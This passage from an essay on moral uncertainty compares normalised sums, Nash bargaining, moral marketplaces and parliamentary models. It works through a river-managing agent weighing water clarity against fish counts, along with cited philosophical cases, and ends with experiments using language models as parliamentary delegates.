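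The river agent could face the same problem. Suppose a fish farm would add a million fish but make the water opaque, lowering clarity by 100 points. On the shared scale, the farm gains 100,000 on the fish reading and loses 100 on the clarity reading. The agent would choose the farm over the reeds even if its credence in the fish reading were little more than one in a thousand. Range normalisation prevents this, because no two actions can differ by more than one unit on any reading.

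MacAskill and colleagues do not regard it as an error when one theory dominates the sum, because a theory on which much more is at stake is meant to have more influence. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That hypothesis would have dominated any calculation of expected value until physicists worked out that it was wrong, and nobody would have said that the end of the world should count for less because the hypothesis was improbable. They concede that letting tiny probabilities of enormous values govern a decision is worrying, but they see this as a problem for decision theory as a whole.

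The reply is less reassuring when the enormous value comes from extending a reading far beyond the records. Physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, but the river's records contain no evidence about whether a million extra fish would be ten thousand times as good as a hundred, or whether the benefit would level off after the first thousand. Both versions of the fish reading fit the records equally well, and adding the cautious one barely helps, because the steeper one still dominates the sum unless its credence is tiny. An agent that adds readings on a common scale therefore needs a limit on how steeply a reading can rise beyond the cases that support it, and that limit cannot be derived from the shared cases.

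## Letting the readings bargain

Two people can agree on a deal without measuring their satisfaction on a shared scale. Each only has to compare the deal, in their own terms, with what will happen without one. Similarly, an agent can imagine a negotiator for each reading and take the action the negotiators would settle on. The agent then needs no exchange rate between fish and points of clarity, but it does need a disagreement point, the outcome the negotiators expect if they reach no agreement.

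### The product of gains

The standard solution comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. For two parties of equal weight, it is the option *a* that maximises

(u₁(a) − u₁(d)) × (u₂(a) − u₂(d))

where *d* is the disagreement point, so each bracket is one party's gain from the deal. An option doesn't qualify if it leaves either party worse off than *d*. Lotteries count as options too, at their expected utility.

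For the river agent, let *d* be doing nothing, so that each action's effects are already gains or losses relative to *d*. Planting reeds scores 6 × 60 = 360. The filter and stocking each cause a loss on one reading, so neither qualifies on its own. Mixing in a small chance of either lowers the score. A nine-in-ten chance of reeds and a one-in-ten chance of the filter scores 6.4 × 50 = 320, and replacing the filter with stocking gives 5 × 64 = 320. If reeds will not grow, the best option is an even coin toss between the filter and stocking, which scores 3 × 30 = 90.

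The dam shows why the agent has to exclude options that are worse than doing nothing. Its two losses multiply to (−4) × (−1,000) = 4,000, which would beat every other option. Once excluded, the dam has no further effect, because it changes neither the gains from the reeds nor the disagreement point. Under range or variance normalisation, the same dam made the agent switch to the filter and kill 40 fish.

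Units don't matter either. If the agent counts fish in hundreds, the reeds score 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 and the coin toss scores 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Every product shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same. Moving a reading's zero point changes u(a) and u(d) by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

### Why a product

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four axioms from which Nash derived his rule:

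- Scale invariance: rescaling one party's utilities doesn't change the solution.
- Pareto optimality: no available option is a Pareto improvement on the solution.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from each party's position, the parties gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that would not have been the solution doesn't change the solution.

The river example shows how these axioms lead to a product. Scale invariance lets the agent divide clarity by 6 and fish by 60, so that planting reeds is worth 1 on each reading and 2 in total. On this scale, the filter and stocking each have a total of 1, doing nothing has a total of 0, and the dam has a total of about −17, so no action or lottery totals more than 2. A larger menu containing every pair of gains that totals 2 or less is the same from either reading's side, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality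 its solution is a gain of 1 for each. Planting reeds gives those gains and is still available when the menu is cut back to what the agent can actually do, so by the fourth axiom it remains the solution. The same steps work for any two-party problem if the agent rescales the gains so that the option with the largest product gives each party 1.

The fourth axiom is the most disputable. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in the 1950s that what a party will settle for may depend on the best it could have hoped for, even if nobody expected it to get that. Economists who replace this axiom with others reach different solutions.

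In *Geometric Rationality*, a series of essays on rules that maximise products or geometric averages, Garrabrant (2022) uses the same rescaling to defend products over sums. Once planting reeds is worth 1 on both readings, it has both the highest total and the highest minimum, so someone who wants to maximise the total and someone who wants to help the worse-off party would both choose it. There is always a scale on which these two aims agree, and Nash's rule finds it. Garrabrant also thinks it is easier to set each party's zero than to compare their units, which is a reason to prefer a rule that needs only the zeros.

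But the agent needs some way to choose the zeros. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a later exposition, sets every party's disagreement value to zero. If the river agent instead used each reading's worst score for any available action, the dam would lower the disagreement point for fish from −40 to −1,000. The filter would then beat the reeds by 14 × 960 = 13,440 to 10 × 1,060 = 10,600, so the dam is harmless only if it cannot change the disagreement point.

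### Credence as bargaining weight

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, were the first to examine Nash's rule closely as a way to handle moral uncertainty. They use a weighted version, which raises each gain to the power of the agent's credence in the theory:

Πᵢ (uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(d))^pᵢ

(Splitting a theory into two identical copies makes no difference, because their exponents add up to the original one.)

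If the disagreement point is doing nothing, the river agent plants reeds when its credence in the clarity reading is between 2/7 and 5/7. Above 5/7, it randomizes between the reeds and the filter. At a credence of 80%, the filter has an 18% chance of being chosen. Even at 99.9%, that chance stays just below 60%, because at 60% the expected gain on the fish reading would be zero. Credence affects how the parties divide the gains, but it cannot push a party below the disagreement point.

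The rule is attractive partly because it tends to choose options that are nearly best on every theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two theories. Option A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option C scores 0 and 1, and option B scores 0.7 on both. If the disagreement point is 0 on each theory, the rule picks B whenever the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. A credence-weighted sum of the scores would do the same, since B's total is always 0.7 and A's equals the credence in the first theory. Outside that range the two rules differ. At a credence of 0.8, for example, the sum picks A, while the bargaining rule picks A with probability 1/3 and B otherwise.

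Bargaining also limits how far one reading can dominate. The fish farm, which would add a million fish and lower clarity by 100 points, wins easily when the agent adds the readings on their shared scale. With equal credences and doing nothing as the disagreement point, the bargain gives the farm a chance of about 4.5% and the filter the rest. The expected gains are 5 points of clarity and about 45,000 fish. If the farm would add a billion fish, its chance would still be about 4.5%, because multiplying the gain on one reading by a thousand barely changes the best division. The agent no longer has to decide how far to trust the fish reading's extreme values, but it does have to accept about a one-in-22 chance of ruining the water.

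The protection is incomplete. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a very improbable theory can still determine the choice if the disagreement point is terrible according to the probable theory and only slightly bad according to the improbable one. Suppose a theory with 99% credence scores two options 1 and 0 and the disagreement point −1,000, while a theory with 1% credence scores the same options 0 and 1 and the disagreement point −0.01. The rule chooses the second option outright, because the negotiator for the probable theory has so much to lose from a breakdown that almost any deal is acceptable. Whether this happens in real cases depends on the disagreement point, and there is no settled way to identify it.

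### Averse to risk, but only between theories

Taking the logarithm of the weighted product gives

Σᵢ pᵢ log(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(d))

This has the same form as the expected choiceworthiness formula, except that it adds the logarithms of the gains. The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the same gain counts for more on a reading that has gained little so far. The agent is therefore averse to risk about which theory is true.

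Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two acts and two equally likely states of the world. The first act scores 2 on one theory and 1 on the other in the first state, and the reverse in the second. The second act scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in both states. On a common scale and with equal credences, the expected choiceworthiness is 1.5 for each act. But the first act has an expected score of 1.5 whichever theory is true, while the second scores 2 or 1 depending on the theory. With a disagreement point of zero, their weighted products are 1.5 and about 1.41, so the bargain favours the first act. (The paper gives 0.58 and 0.5, which are the base-2 logarithms of these products.)

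This kind of risk aversion breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that two equally good options remain equally good when the agent mixes each with the same chance of a third. Suppose A and B are equally good. Mixing each half-and-half with A gives A itself and a coin toss between A and B, so these should be equally good too. Under Nash's rule, the toss can be strictly better than either option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness must break one of the axioms.

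Garrabrant argues that breaking this axiom can be reasonable, using the example of a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. If these were the only options, they would choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. Then Bob gets an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. They agree to go to Atlanta if the job falls through, since the chance of California already gives Bob most of the expected benefit. The possibility of California has reversed their choice between the other two cities. If the job does fall through, they keep to the agreement and will not pay to switch to Boston, so nobody can profit from the reversal. This defence works only for an agent that sticks to its plan even when the outcome that justified it doesn't happen.

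### The compromise and the coin

James wants to do as much good as possible with a fixed charitable budget. On one moral theory, money for poverty relief does far more good than money for animal welfare, and on the other, the reverse is true. On both theories, the good done is proportional to the amount spent. Many people in his position would want to split the money. A weighted sum cannot justify this, because it puts everything into one cause unless both do equally well. Nash's rule can justify a split. If the disagreement point is the worst outcome on each theory and James has 60% credence in the first, he gives 60% to poverty relief and 40% to animal welfare.

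Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who invented this case, at first appear to count it in favour of bargaining, but they conclude that the weighted sum handles it better. The bargaining rule ranks the split no higher than tossing a weighted coin that sends James's whole budget to poverty relief with 60% probability and to animal welfare with 40%. The expected value on each theory is the same, and the rule depends only on those values. Most people who want to split the money would not accept the coin as a substitute, so they would reject the rule's reason for splitting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that either spending has diminishing returns, in which case a weighted sum can also recommend a split, or splitting is no better than backing one cause, whatever intuition suggests.

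They also consider the defence that if thousands of people in James's position each tossed a coin, the total would be divided in almost exactly the right proportions. They reply that this mixes up two problems, since a rule for moral uncertainty should first determine what one person ought to do, and only then deal with coordination. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022), is not sure that tossing a coin is implausible in the first place.

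A similar case arises for the river if a small patch of reeds would add exactly 3 points of clarity and 30 fish. The reeds score 90, the same as the coin toss between the filter and stocking, which will either kill 40 fish or cost 4 points of clarity. The two options have the same expected utility on each reading, and a utility function over lotteries already includes an attitude to risk. If the designer meant one of the readings, the options are equally good by the designer's own standard, so the objection is weaker for a translated goal than for James. But this assumes that the readings are right about risk, and the agent couldn't have learned that from the river's records, which contain no gambles. Two versions of the fish reading could agree on every past river and disagree about whether a coin toss is as good as getting its average outcome for certain.

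### Small worlds

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection is that the verdict depends on how the agent divides its life into decisions. Jenny has to make two independent choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the extinction cause. The common-sense theory strongly favours letting the two die and slightly favours the homeless. In each cell, the utilitarian score comes first:

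| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Support the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If Jenny treats this as a single choice among four combinations, and the disagreement point is −10 on each theory, then letting two die and reducing extinction risk scores 19 × 19 = 361, higher than any other combination or lottery. This combination follows each theory on the issue that matters more under that theory.

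If she takes the choices one at a time, there is nothing to trade. The theories disagree about the two options in each choice, so under Nash's rule she tosses a fair coin. One of the choices matters little on one theory, but this doesn't affect the result because nothing inside a single choice shows it. Deciding separately is worse on both theories, since two coin tosses give an expected score of 0 on each, compared with 9 from the combined choice.

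Making decisions separately can also stop the river agent from acting at all. Suppose it can run the filter this month and stock fish next month, and the effects add up. Together they give 10 − 4 = 6 points of clarity and 100 − 40 = 60 fish, which is exactly as good as planting reeds. If the agent considers each job separately, with doing nothing as the disagreement point, it rejects the filter because it would lose 40 fish and rejects stocking because it would lose 4 points of clarity.

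Bargaining over everything at once would require an agent to choose a complete plan for the rest of its life, which is impractical, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see any smaller choice of boundaries as arbitrary. They point out that a weighted sum avoids this problem as long as the theories agree that the issues are separate. If the units stay fixed, an action that adds to the total on its own also adds to it as part of a larger plan.

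Only sums whose units stay the same across decisions have this advantage. If Jenny applies range normalisation to each choice separately, her theories tie on both. If her credence in utilitarianism then rises to 51%, she kills the one person and funds the extinction cause, which is the worst combination on the common-sense theory. If she instead normalises across the four combinations together, she lets the two die. Kaczmarek and colleagues note in a footnote that normalised sums have a small-worlds problem of their own. The objection therefore supports broad normalisation, or units from a shared past, but not adding in general.

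In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of the normalised sum. Bargaining can ignore an option like the dam if the disagreement point is suitably chosen, and the normalised sum can do so if it measures the spread only over Pareto-optimal options. Bargaining is somewhat better at resisting domination by improbable theories, which they regard as the most plausible reason to disagree with their conclusion. The coin toss and small worlds count against bargaining. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which approach is better.

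### Property instead of a single pot

In the bargains so far, the negotiators argue over one decision that none of them owns. Kaczmarek and colleagues' moral marketplace theory instead gives an imagined representative of each moral theory a share of the agent's resources, in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. The disagreement point is the outcome when they make no contract and each spends its own share on whatever its theory recommends. Because the shares already reflect credence, Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's rule without weights. The idea developed from Lloyd's paper and from the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), in which Michael Plant also gave each theory resources in proportion to credence.

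The theory's main selling point is how it handles divided donations. Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which it is the reverse. If she spends *d* per cent of her fortune on deworming, her expected choiceworthiness on a common scale is

0.6 × (100 + 4*d*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*

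so a weighted sum tells her to give everything to deworming. In the marketplace, neither representative has anything to offer the other, and the money goes 60–40.

Nash's rule with other disagreement points gives the same split only under special conditions. Lloyd shows that it often departs from proportional shares when one theory's values are not linear in the money spent. Suppose the theory with 60% credence values a share *h* of the budget at √*h*, the other values the remainder at 1 − *h*, and the disagreement point is zero for both. The weighted product is then largest when *h* is 3/7, so the more probable theory gets only 43% of the money. That theory values its first dollars most, which weakens its bargaining position. Ownership prevents this because the theory's representative can always refuse a deal and keep the 60%.

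Contracts become useful when the theories work against each other. In the case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Procreation, Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people seriously harms them. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares of her money that go to each, the two theories value the result at

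10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

If each representative spends its half on its favourite programme, the effects cancel out and both theories score 0. If both pay for bed nets, both score 3. But neither will do this without a contract, because if only one buys bed nets while the other funds its favourite programme, the first scores −3.5 and the second 6.5. The product of the gains is 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)², which is largest when all the money goes to bed nets. Adding the gains gives the same answer here, because they sum to 6*m*. Procreation is therefore an argument against splitting money without negotiation, but it doesn't favour a contract over adding the gains.

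When nobody can divide the resource, each representative gets a lottery ticket instead. Its chance of winning equals the agent's credence in its theory, and the winner decides what the agent does, subject to any contracts. In Mining Safari, ten giraffes are trapped in shaft A of a flooding mine and twenty canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Partly blocking both kills them all, and leaving both open saves some of each kind. The agent is evenly split between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary counts as much as a giraffe, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much:

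| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

If the representatives make no contract, the lottery is a coin toss between blocking A and blocking B, with expected scores of 15 and 7.5. Agreeing to block neither shaft gives 16 and 8. The gains are 1 and 0.5, their product is 0.5, and no other contract gives a larger product.

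This time the sum gives a different answer from the contract. Both views give a giraffe a value of 1, so they share a unit, and the totals are 25 for blocking B, 24 for blocking neither and 20 for blocking A. An agent that accepts this unit should save the canaries and let the giraffes drown. Range normalisation would give the same answer as the contract, by 1.6 to 1.5. The paper's table and calculations score blocking neither at 16 and 8, but its description has six giraffes and twelve canaries surviving, which would score 18 and 9. With those scores, the sum would give the same answer as the contract. On the table's figures, the case mostly shows what is lost by ignoring a common scale when there is one, as there usually is for readings with a shared past.

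The lottery is harder to accept when no contract is possible. In another of the paper's cases, an agent can push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two people, and has 10% credence in a theory that requires this and 90% in one that forbids it. The representatives want opposite things, so there is a 10% chance that the agent pushes him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which the agent takes the action that the lottery would most probably select. If the river agent cannot plant reeds and has 51% credence in the clarity reading, it runs the filter under this version. It is then following the more probable reading again, with the sudden switch at 50% that a compromise was supposed to avoid.

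A representative who doesn't care about an issue causes a different problem. George, for example, could buy his dream car or give the money to a malaria charity. Common-sense morality allows either, while a more demanding theory requires the donation. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that he may give only the share that matches his credence in the demanding theory, since the common-sense representative has no reason to trade. They like this result because it leaves George some freedom. But giving everything would be better on one theory and no worse on the other, so the smaller gift violates Nash's axiom of Pareto optimality. An agent trying to carry out somebody else's goal has no such freedom to protect, so it has no reason to pass up the improvement.

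### Plans that an agent can decide on

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer the small-worlds problem with a rule they call decisionism, under which an agent's options are the plans it can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations of killing and giving, so she should treat killing and giving as one choice, and let the two die while funding the extinction cause. No human can decide on a complete plan for the rest of a lifetime, so the rule doesn't require one. The boundaries of a decision are no longer arbitrary, because they depend on what the agent can decide.

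This is a reasonable answer for people, whose planning abilities are limited in roughly similar ways. An artificial agent might be able to decide on plans covering years of work, which helps in one respect because longer plans contain more opportunities to trade. Thirty yes-or-no decisions already produce about a billion plans, but the agent wouldn't necessarily have to examine them all. The plan with the highest weighted product also maximises a weighted sum in which each reading's weight is its credence divided by its gain under that plan. If the effects of different decisions add up, the agent can bargain once to find these weights and then use them in each decision separately, provided it can settle any ties. In Jenny's case both gains are 19, so the weights are equal. She chooses letting two die (19 points) over killing one (1 point), then the extinction cause (19) over the homeless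 (1), and reaches the right combination one choice at a time.

But the weights depend on which future decisions the agent includes and how probable it thinks they are. Broad normalisation has the same problem. Decisionism also makes today's choice depend on the agent's planning ability. If the river agent can plan one month ahead, it leaves the filter off. If an upgrade lets it plan two months ahead, it runs the filter now and stocks fish later, even though its readings, its credences and the river haven't changed. Two copies of the agent with different amounts of computing power could therefore disagree about what to do today.

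Decisionism also requires an agent that can bind itself to its plan, and a machine may be better at this than a person. Once the agent has run the filter, the gain in clarity is secure. If it then bargains afresh over stocking, with doing nothing as the disagreement point, it will refuse to stock, because stocking lowers clarity by 4 points. It ends up with 40 dead fish and no new ones, which the original bargain would have ruled out.

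An agent that binds itself to a deal takes a risk if it is still learning what its goal meant. Suppose that between the two months it finds a note from the designer showing that "healthy" meant clear water. If it stocked fish to honour the deal, it would give up 4 points of clarity for a reading it knows is wrong. The contract could have included an exception for such a note, but only if the agent had thought of it when making the plan. A long plan written in terms of the agent's current model of the world would also need translating again if the agent replaced that model, as it did the previous one.

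## A parliament of delegates

The parliamentary model describes a debate and a vote but doesn't specify how to calculate the result, whereas Nash's formula gives the result of a negotiation without describing how the negotiators reach it. Nick Bostrom sketched the model in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009). Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain for one another's support, and the agent does what they vote for. Bostrom called this "a kind of metaphor" and didn't think it was exactly right. Newberry and Ord (2021) gave a formal account in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* and dated Bostrom's first suggestion of the idea to 2006.

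Bostrom's example is a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The parliament would mostly serve the person's own interests, but the utilitarian delegates could give way on most issues in return for getting their way on the few they care about most. The person might then live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on risks to humanity's survival.

### Seats, deals and votes

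In a parliament of a hundred delegates, a theory gets one delegate for each percentage point of credence the agent has in it. (If the credences include fractions of a point, the agent can imagine a larger parliament.) The delegates consider motions, each of which is a choice among several options. Before voting, they may trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote for one option.

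Newberry and Ord prefer to settle the motion by proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so an option with 16 of 100 votes has a 16% chance. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, a bloc of 51 delegates can ignore the other 49. Under proportional chances voting, each of the 100 votes shifts an option's chance of winning by one percentage point, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority for its votes.

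However, the lottery will sometimes pick an option that almost nobody supported. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord adopt an earlier suggestion of Bostrom's. The delegates believe that a lottery will decide, and they negotiate on that basis, but the agent then takes whichever option got the most votes. Real legislators would eventually notice, but this can work with imaginary delegates because they believe whatever the agent stipulates.

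### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views. Three are forms of utilitarianism that differ in whether they count the welfare of humans only, of vertebrates, or of all animals including clams. Each of these permits only the dish that is best by its own standard. The fourth view is a rule against eating pork.

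| View | Kira's credence | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 40% | Pie |
| Vertebrate welfare | 30% | Linguine |
| Animal welfare | 10% | Curry |
| No pork | 20% | Linguine or curry |

If Kira follows the view she finds most probable, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, with a combined credence of 50%. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry because none of the delegates objects to it strongly, even though the views that permit it have a combined credence of only 30%. The animal-welfare delegates would try to talk the others out of the clams, and everyone except the human-welfare delegates would try to talk them out of the pork. A weighted sum would probably choose the curry too, because much more is at stake on the views that forbid the other dishes.

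The example has no numbers, and the prediction is harder to derive than it looks. The human-welfare delegates rank curry last, so any lottery over the three dishes is at least as good for them as curry for certain. Nothing the others can offer within this one dinner would persuade them to cast their forty votes for curry. Linguine is an easier compromise, since it is the first or second choice of ninety delegates. Curry becomes likely if dinner is one motion among many, because the human-welfare delegates lose little by conceding dinner and can ask in return for votes on something that matters more to them.

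### The river parliament

If the river agent gives both readings equal credence, fifty delegates represent the clarity reading and fifty represent the fish reading. Without a deal, half would vote for the filter and half for stocking, and the lottery they expect would yield, on average, 3 points of clarity and 30 fish. Reeds would yield 6 points and 60 fish. Both sides prefer the reeds, so everyone votes for them, and the agent chooses them whether it holds a real lottery or counts the votes.

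The false belief matters when one side has a majority. If 51 delegates stood for clarity and knew that the option with the most votes would win, they would choose the filter and refuse to negotiate. Because they expect a lottery, they settle for the reeds.

Now let the credence in clarity be 0.9. If the ninety clarity delegates vote for the filter and the ten fish delegates vote for stocking, the lottery is worth

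- 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−4) = 8.6 points of clarity
- 0.9 × (−40) + 0.1 × 100 = −26 fish

The clarity delegates would not accept reeds for certain, since 6 is less than 8.6, but both sides can gain from a mixture of the filter and the reeds. To predict which mixture, the agent needs a theory of bargaining. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one contributor proposed the lottery without trades as the natural disagreement point. The same thread pointed out that a Nash product taken over all the delegates gives each theory an exponent in proportion to its seats. If *q* is the filter's chance of winning, the delegates therefore maximise

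(6 + 4*q* − 8.6)^0.9 × (60 − 100*q* + 26)^0.1

The maximum is at a *q* of about 0.84, which leaves 0.16 for the reeds. The ten fish delegates give up on stocking and vote for reeds, and about six clarity delegates join them. The expected result is roughly 9.4 points of clarity and −24 fish, which is better for both sides than 8.6 and −26.

Then the agent counts the votes, and the filter wins by 84 to 16. The fish reading ends up with −40, which is worse than the deal and worse than the lottery its delegates thought they could fall back on. They traded their votes for a chance of reeds that never existed. (With equal exponents, the filter's chance would be about 76%, and it would still win outright.)

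The count also brings back the abrupt switches that the lottery was meant to remove. With credence as the exponent, reeds win the vote when credence in clarity is between about 26% and 74%. Just above 74% the filter wins everything, and just below 26% stocking does. If reeds will not grow, the sides have nothing to trade, and the switch at 50% returns.

Splitting a reading into versions can also change the winner. Suppose that reeds will not grow and that the clarity reading comes in seven versions, each with 10% credence and each favouring a slightly different filter. The delegates for these versions expect a lottery, so they see no point in uniting behind one filter. Each filter gets 10 votes, stocking gets 30, and the agent stocks fish although it is 70% sure that it should filter. A real lottery would have chosen one of the filters 70% of the time. Newberry and Ord argue that their procedure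 doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides its theories. This is true when the versions agree about the choice, but a trivial disagreement is enough to make it false.

### Straight lines and compromises

Newberry and Ord think that weighted sums tend to miss compromises, and they support this with a diagram in which each option is a point whose coordinates are its values on two theories. Option A is excellent on the first theory and barely acceptable on the second, while option B is the reverse. Intuitively, an option that is fairly good on both theories would be better than A or B.

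A weighted sum gives the same score to all points on a straight line whose slope depends on the credences and the exchange rate between the theories. The recommended option is the first one this line touches as it slides in from the top right. If the compromise lies below the segment joining A and B, the line touches A or B first, whatever its slope. If the compromise lies above the segment, the line touches it first only within a limited range of slopes.

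An option lies below the segment if some lottery between A and B beats it on both theories. For example, a small patch of reeds might add 2 points of clarity and 20 fish, while a coin toss between the filter and stocking gives 3 and 30 on average. In Newberry and Ord's preferred parliament, delegates who make no deal face a lottery between A and B, which is a point on the segment. Moving from that point to one below the segment makes at least one side worse off, so delegates who judge lotteries by expected utility will never all agree to it. Newberry and Ord claim only that some versions of the parliament can choose such options, and the version with proportional chances voting does not seem to be one of them.

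Large reed beds lie well above the segment, and in that case the credence-weighted sum and the parliament give nearly the same results. On the scale taken from the river's past records, where ten fish equal one point of clarity, the weighted sum chooses reeds when the credence in clarity is between 29% and 71%. The parliament chooses them between 26% and 74%, or between 20% and 80% if the sides bargain with equal exponents. The parliament therefore finds this compromise slightly more often, but its larger advantage is that, like bargaining, it needs no exchange rate between fish and clarity.

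### Cycles, bundles and missing rules

Newberry and Ord are frank about the costs. The first is that the parliament's choices can run in a circle, as they also can when an agent normalises over one decision at a time. Three theories with equal credence are enough:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

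When delegates vote on only two options at a time, they have nothing to trade. Their votes can then form a cycle in which A beats B by two thirds to one third, B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

The river agent's delegates cannot produce a voting cycle as long as their readings are all blends of clarity and fish. As the weight on clarity rises from 0 to 1, the preference between any two actions reverses at most once. If the delegates are ordered by that weight, the reversal splits them into two groups, and the group that includes the middle delegate has the majority. Every vote between two actions therefore follows the middle delegate's ranking, which cannot be circular. A cycle would require a different kind of reading, such as one on which a healthy river is one that never floods.

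Choosing a different voting rule would not remove the problem in general. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which looks for a voting rule that a learning agent could use, cites Arrow's theorem, which implies that any voting system without chance must be a dictatorship if it respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant alternatives. The paper treats voting by lottery as a possible way to avoid this result, but one with significant problems of its own.

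The parliament also shares bargaining's small-worlds problem, because a theory's number of seats doesn't reflect how much any one motion matters under that theory. The LessWrong thread gives an extreme case with a single decision. Option A is vastly worse than option B under one theory and very slightly better under another, which is very slightly more probable. With only one decision, the delegates have nothing to trade, so A wins.

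Bundling motions helps because delegates can then trade votes. Suppose the river agent, again with 90% credence in clarity, can also build a fish ladder past a weir, which would add 200 fish and reduce clarity by a tenth of a point. As a separate motion, the ladder loses by 90 votes to 10. If the delegates consider the ladder and the filter together, the fish delegates can offer their ten votes for the filter in exchange for the ladder. Both measures then pass unanimously, and the river gains 9.9 points of clarity and 160 fish, instead of gaining 10 points and losing 40 fish. Bostrom had this kind of concession in mind. The false belief protects the minority here, because the clarity delegates would have had no reason to trade if they had known that they would win both votes anyway.

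Contributors to the thread proposed ways to get the same effect when only one decision is due. The delegates could negotiate before they know which decisions will come up. Or the agent could add motions it never intends to carry out, so that the delegates have something to trade, though the contributor who suggested this admitted it was ugly.

Newberry and Ord grant that a single motion covering every future decision would remove the inconsistency but give little or no practical guidance. They recommend that the agent instead use common sense and convene the parliament for decisions with real moral stakes and reasonably clear options. A person can use that advice, but an artificial agent needs a rule, and whether the ladder gets built depends on which rule it has.

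Their more theoretical reply is that some such drawback is nearly unavoidable. They cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any way of handling uncertainty about ordinary facts lets tiny chances of enormous stakes dominate, is too timid about small risks, or produces intransitive choices. A parliament limits how far an improbable theory can dominate, so it must have one of the other two problems. They add in a footnote that timid approaches might be worth exploring.

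The remaining objection is that the model is incomplete. In a comment reproduced in the thread, Bostrom acknowledged that he had no rule for setting the agenda and no full account of which negotiating tactics to forbid. Newberry and Ord supply a voting rule but concede that real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and that a complete specification might be as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They consider this a challenge rather than a refutation, and see some use in the looseness because it lets other approaches be treated as parliaments with particular rules. Following one's favourite theory gives the largest party absolute power. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is range voting in which delegates score every option honestly and make no deals, and the option with the highest total wins. Range normalisation is the special case in which each delegate's scores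 must run from 0 to 1. But a framework that includes all the rival answers doesn't help an agent decide what to do about its river.

### Parliaments of language models

Language models could play the delegates and produce the missing debate. No published experiment appears to have combined seats in proportion to credence, vote trading and proportional chances voting, and none has used delegates to represent rival readings of one goal. Several projects have built or tested parts of the procedure.

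Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* is ordinary software, and its delegates do not debate. Users choose how many delegates each worldview gets and which of several procedures the tool uses to divide a charitable budget. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) describes a design closer to Newberry and Ord's proposal, in which delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics rewrite one another's answers to a moral question. The design ends by adding up the delegates' scores, weighted by credence, rather than by a vote.

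They tested only the scoring. They showed three chatbots forty example answers that people had rated on each of the three theories, then asked the chatbots to rate twenty more. The squared error was 57% lower on average than when the same chatbots gave one overall score without seeing the examples. This comparison heavily favours the parliament, because a single number cannot match three different ratings, even if the model could predict each one accurately.

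Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, came closer to a working parliament. OpenAI's o3 model played six characters, including a consequentialist, a virtue ethicist and an intensive-care nurse. The six had to recommend a rule for sharing 32 ventilators among 58 patients. They made opening statements, replied to one another and voted by secret ballot on four fixed options. In a second debate, a Kantian and a legal adviser replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist.

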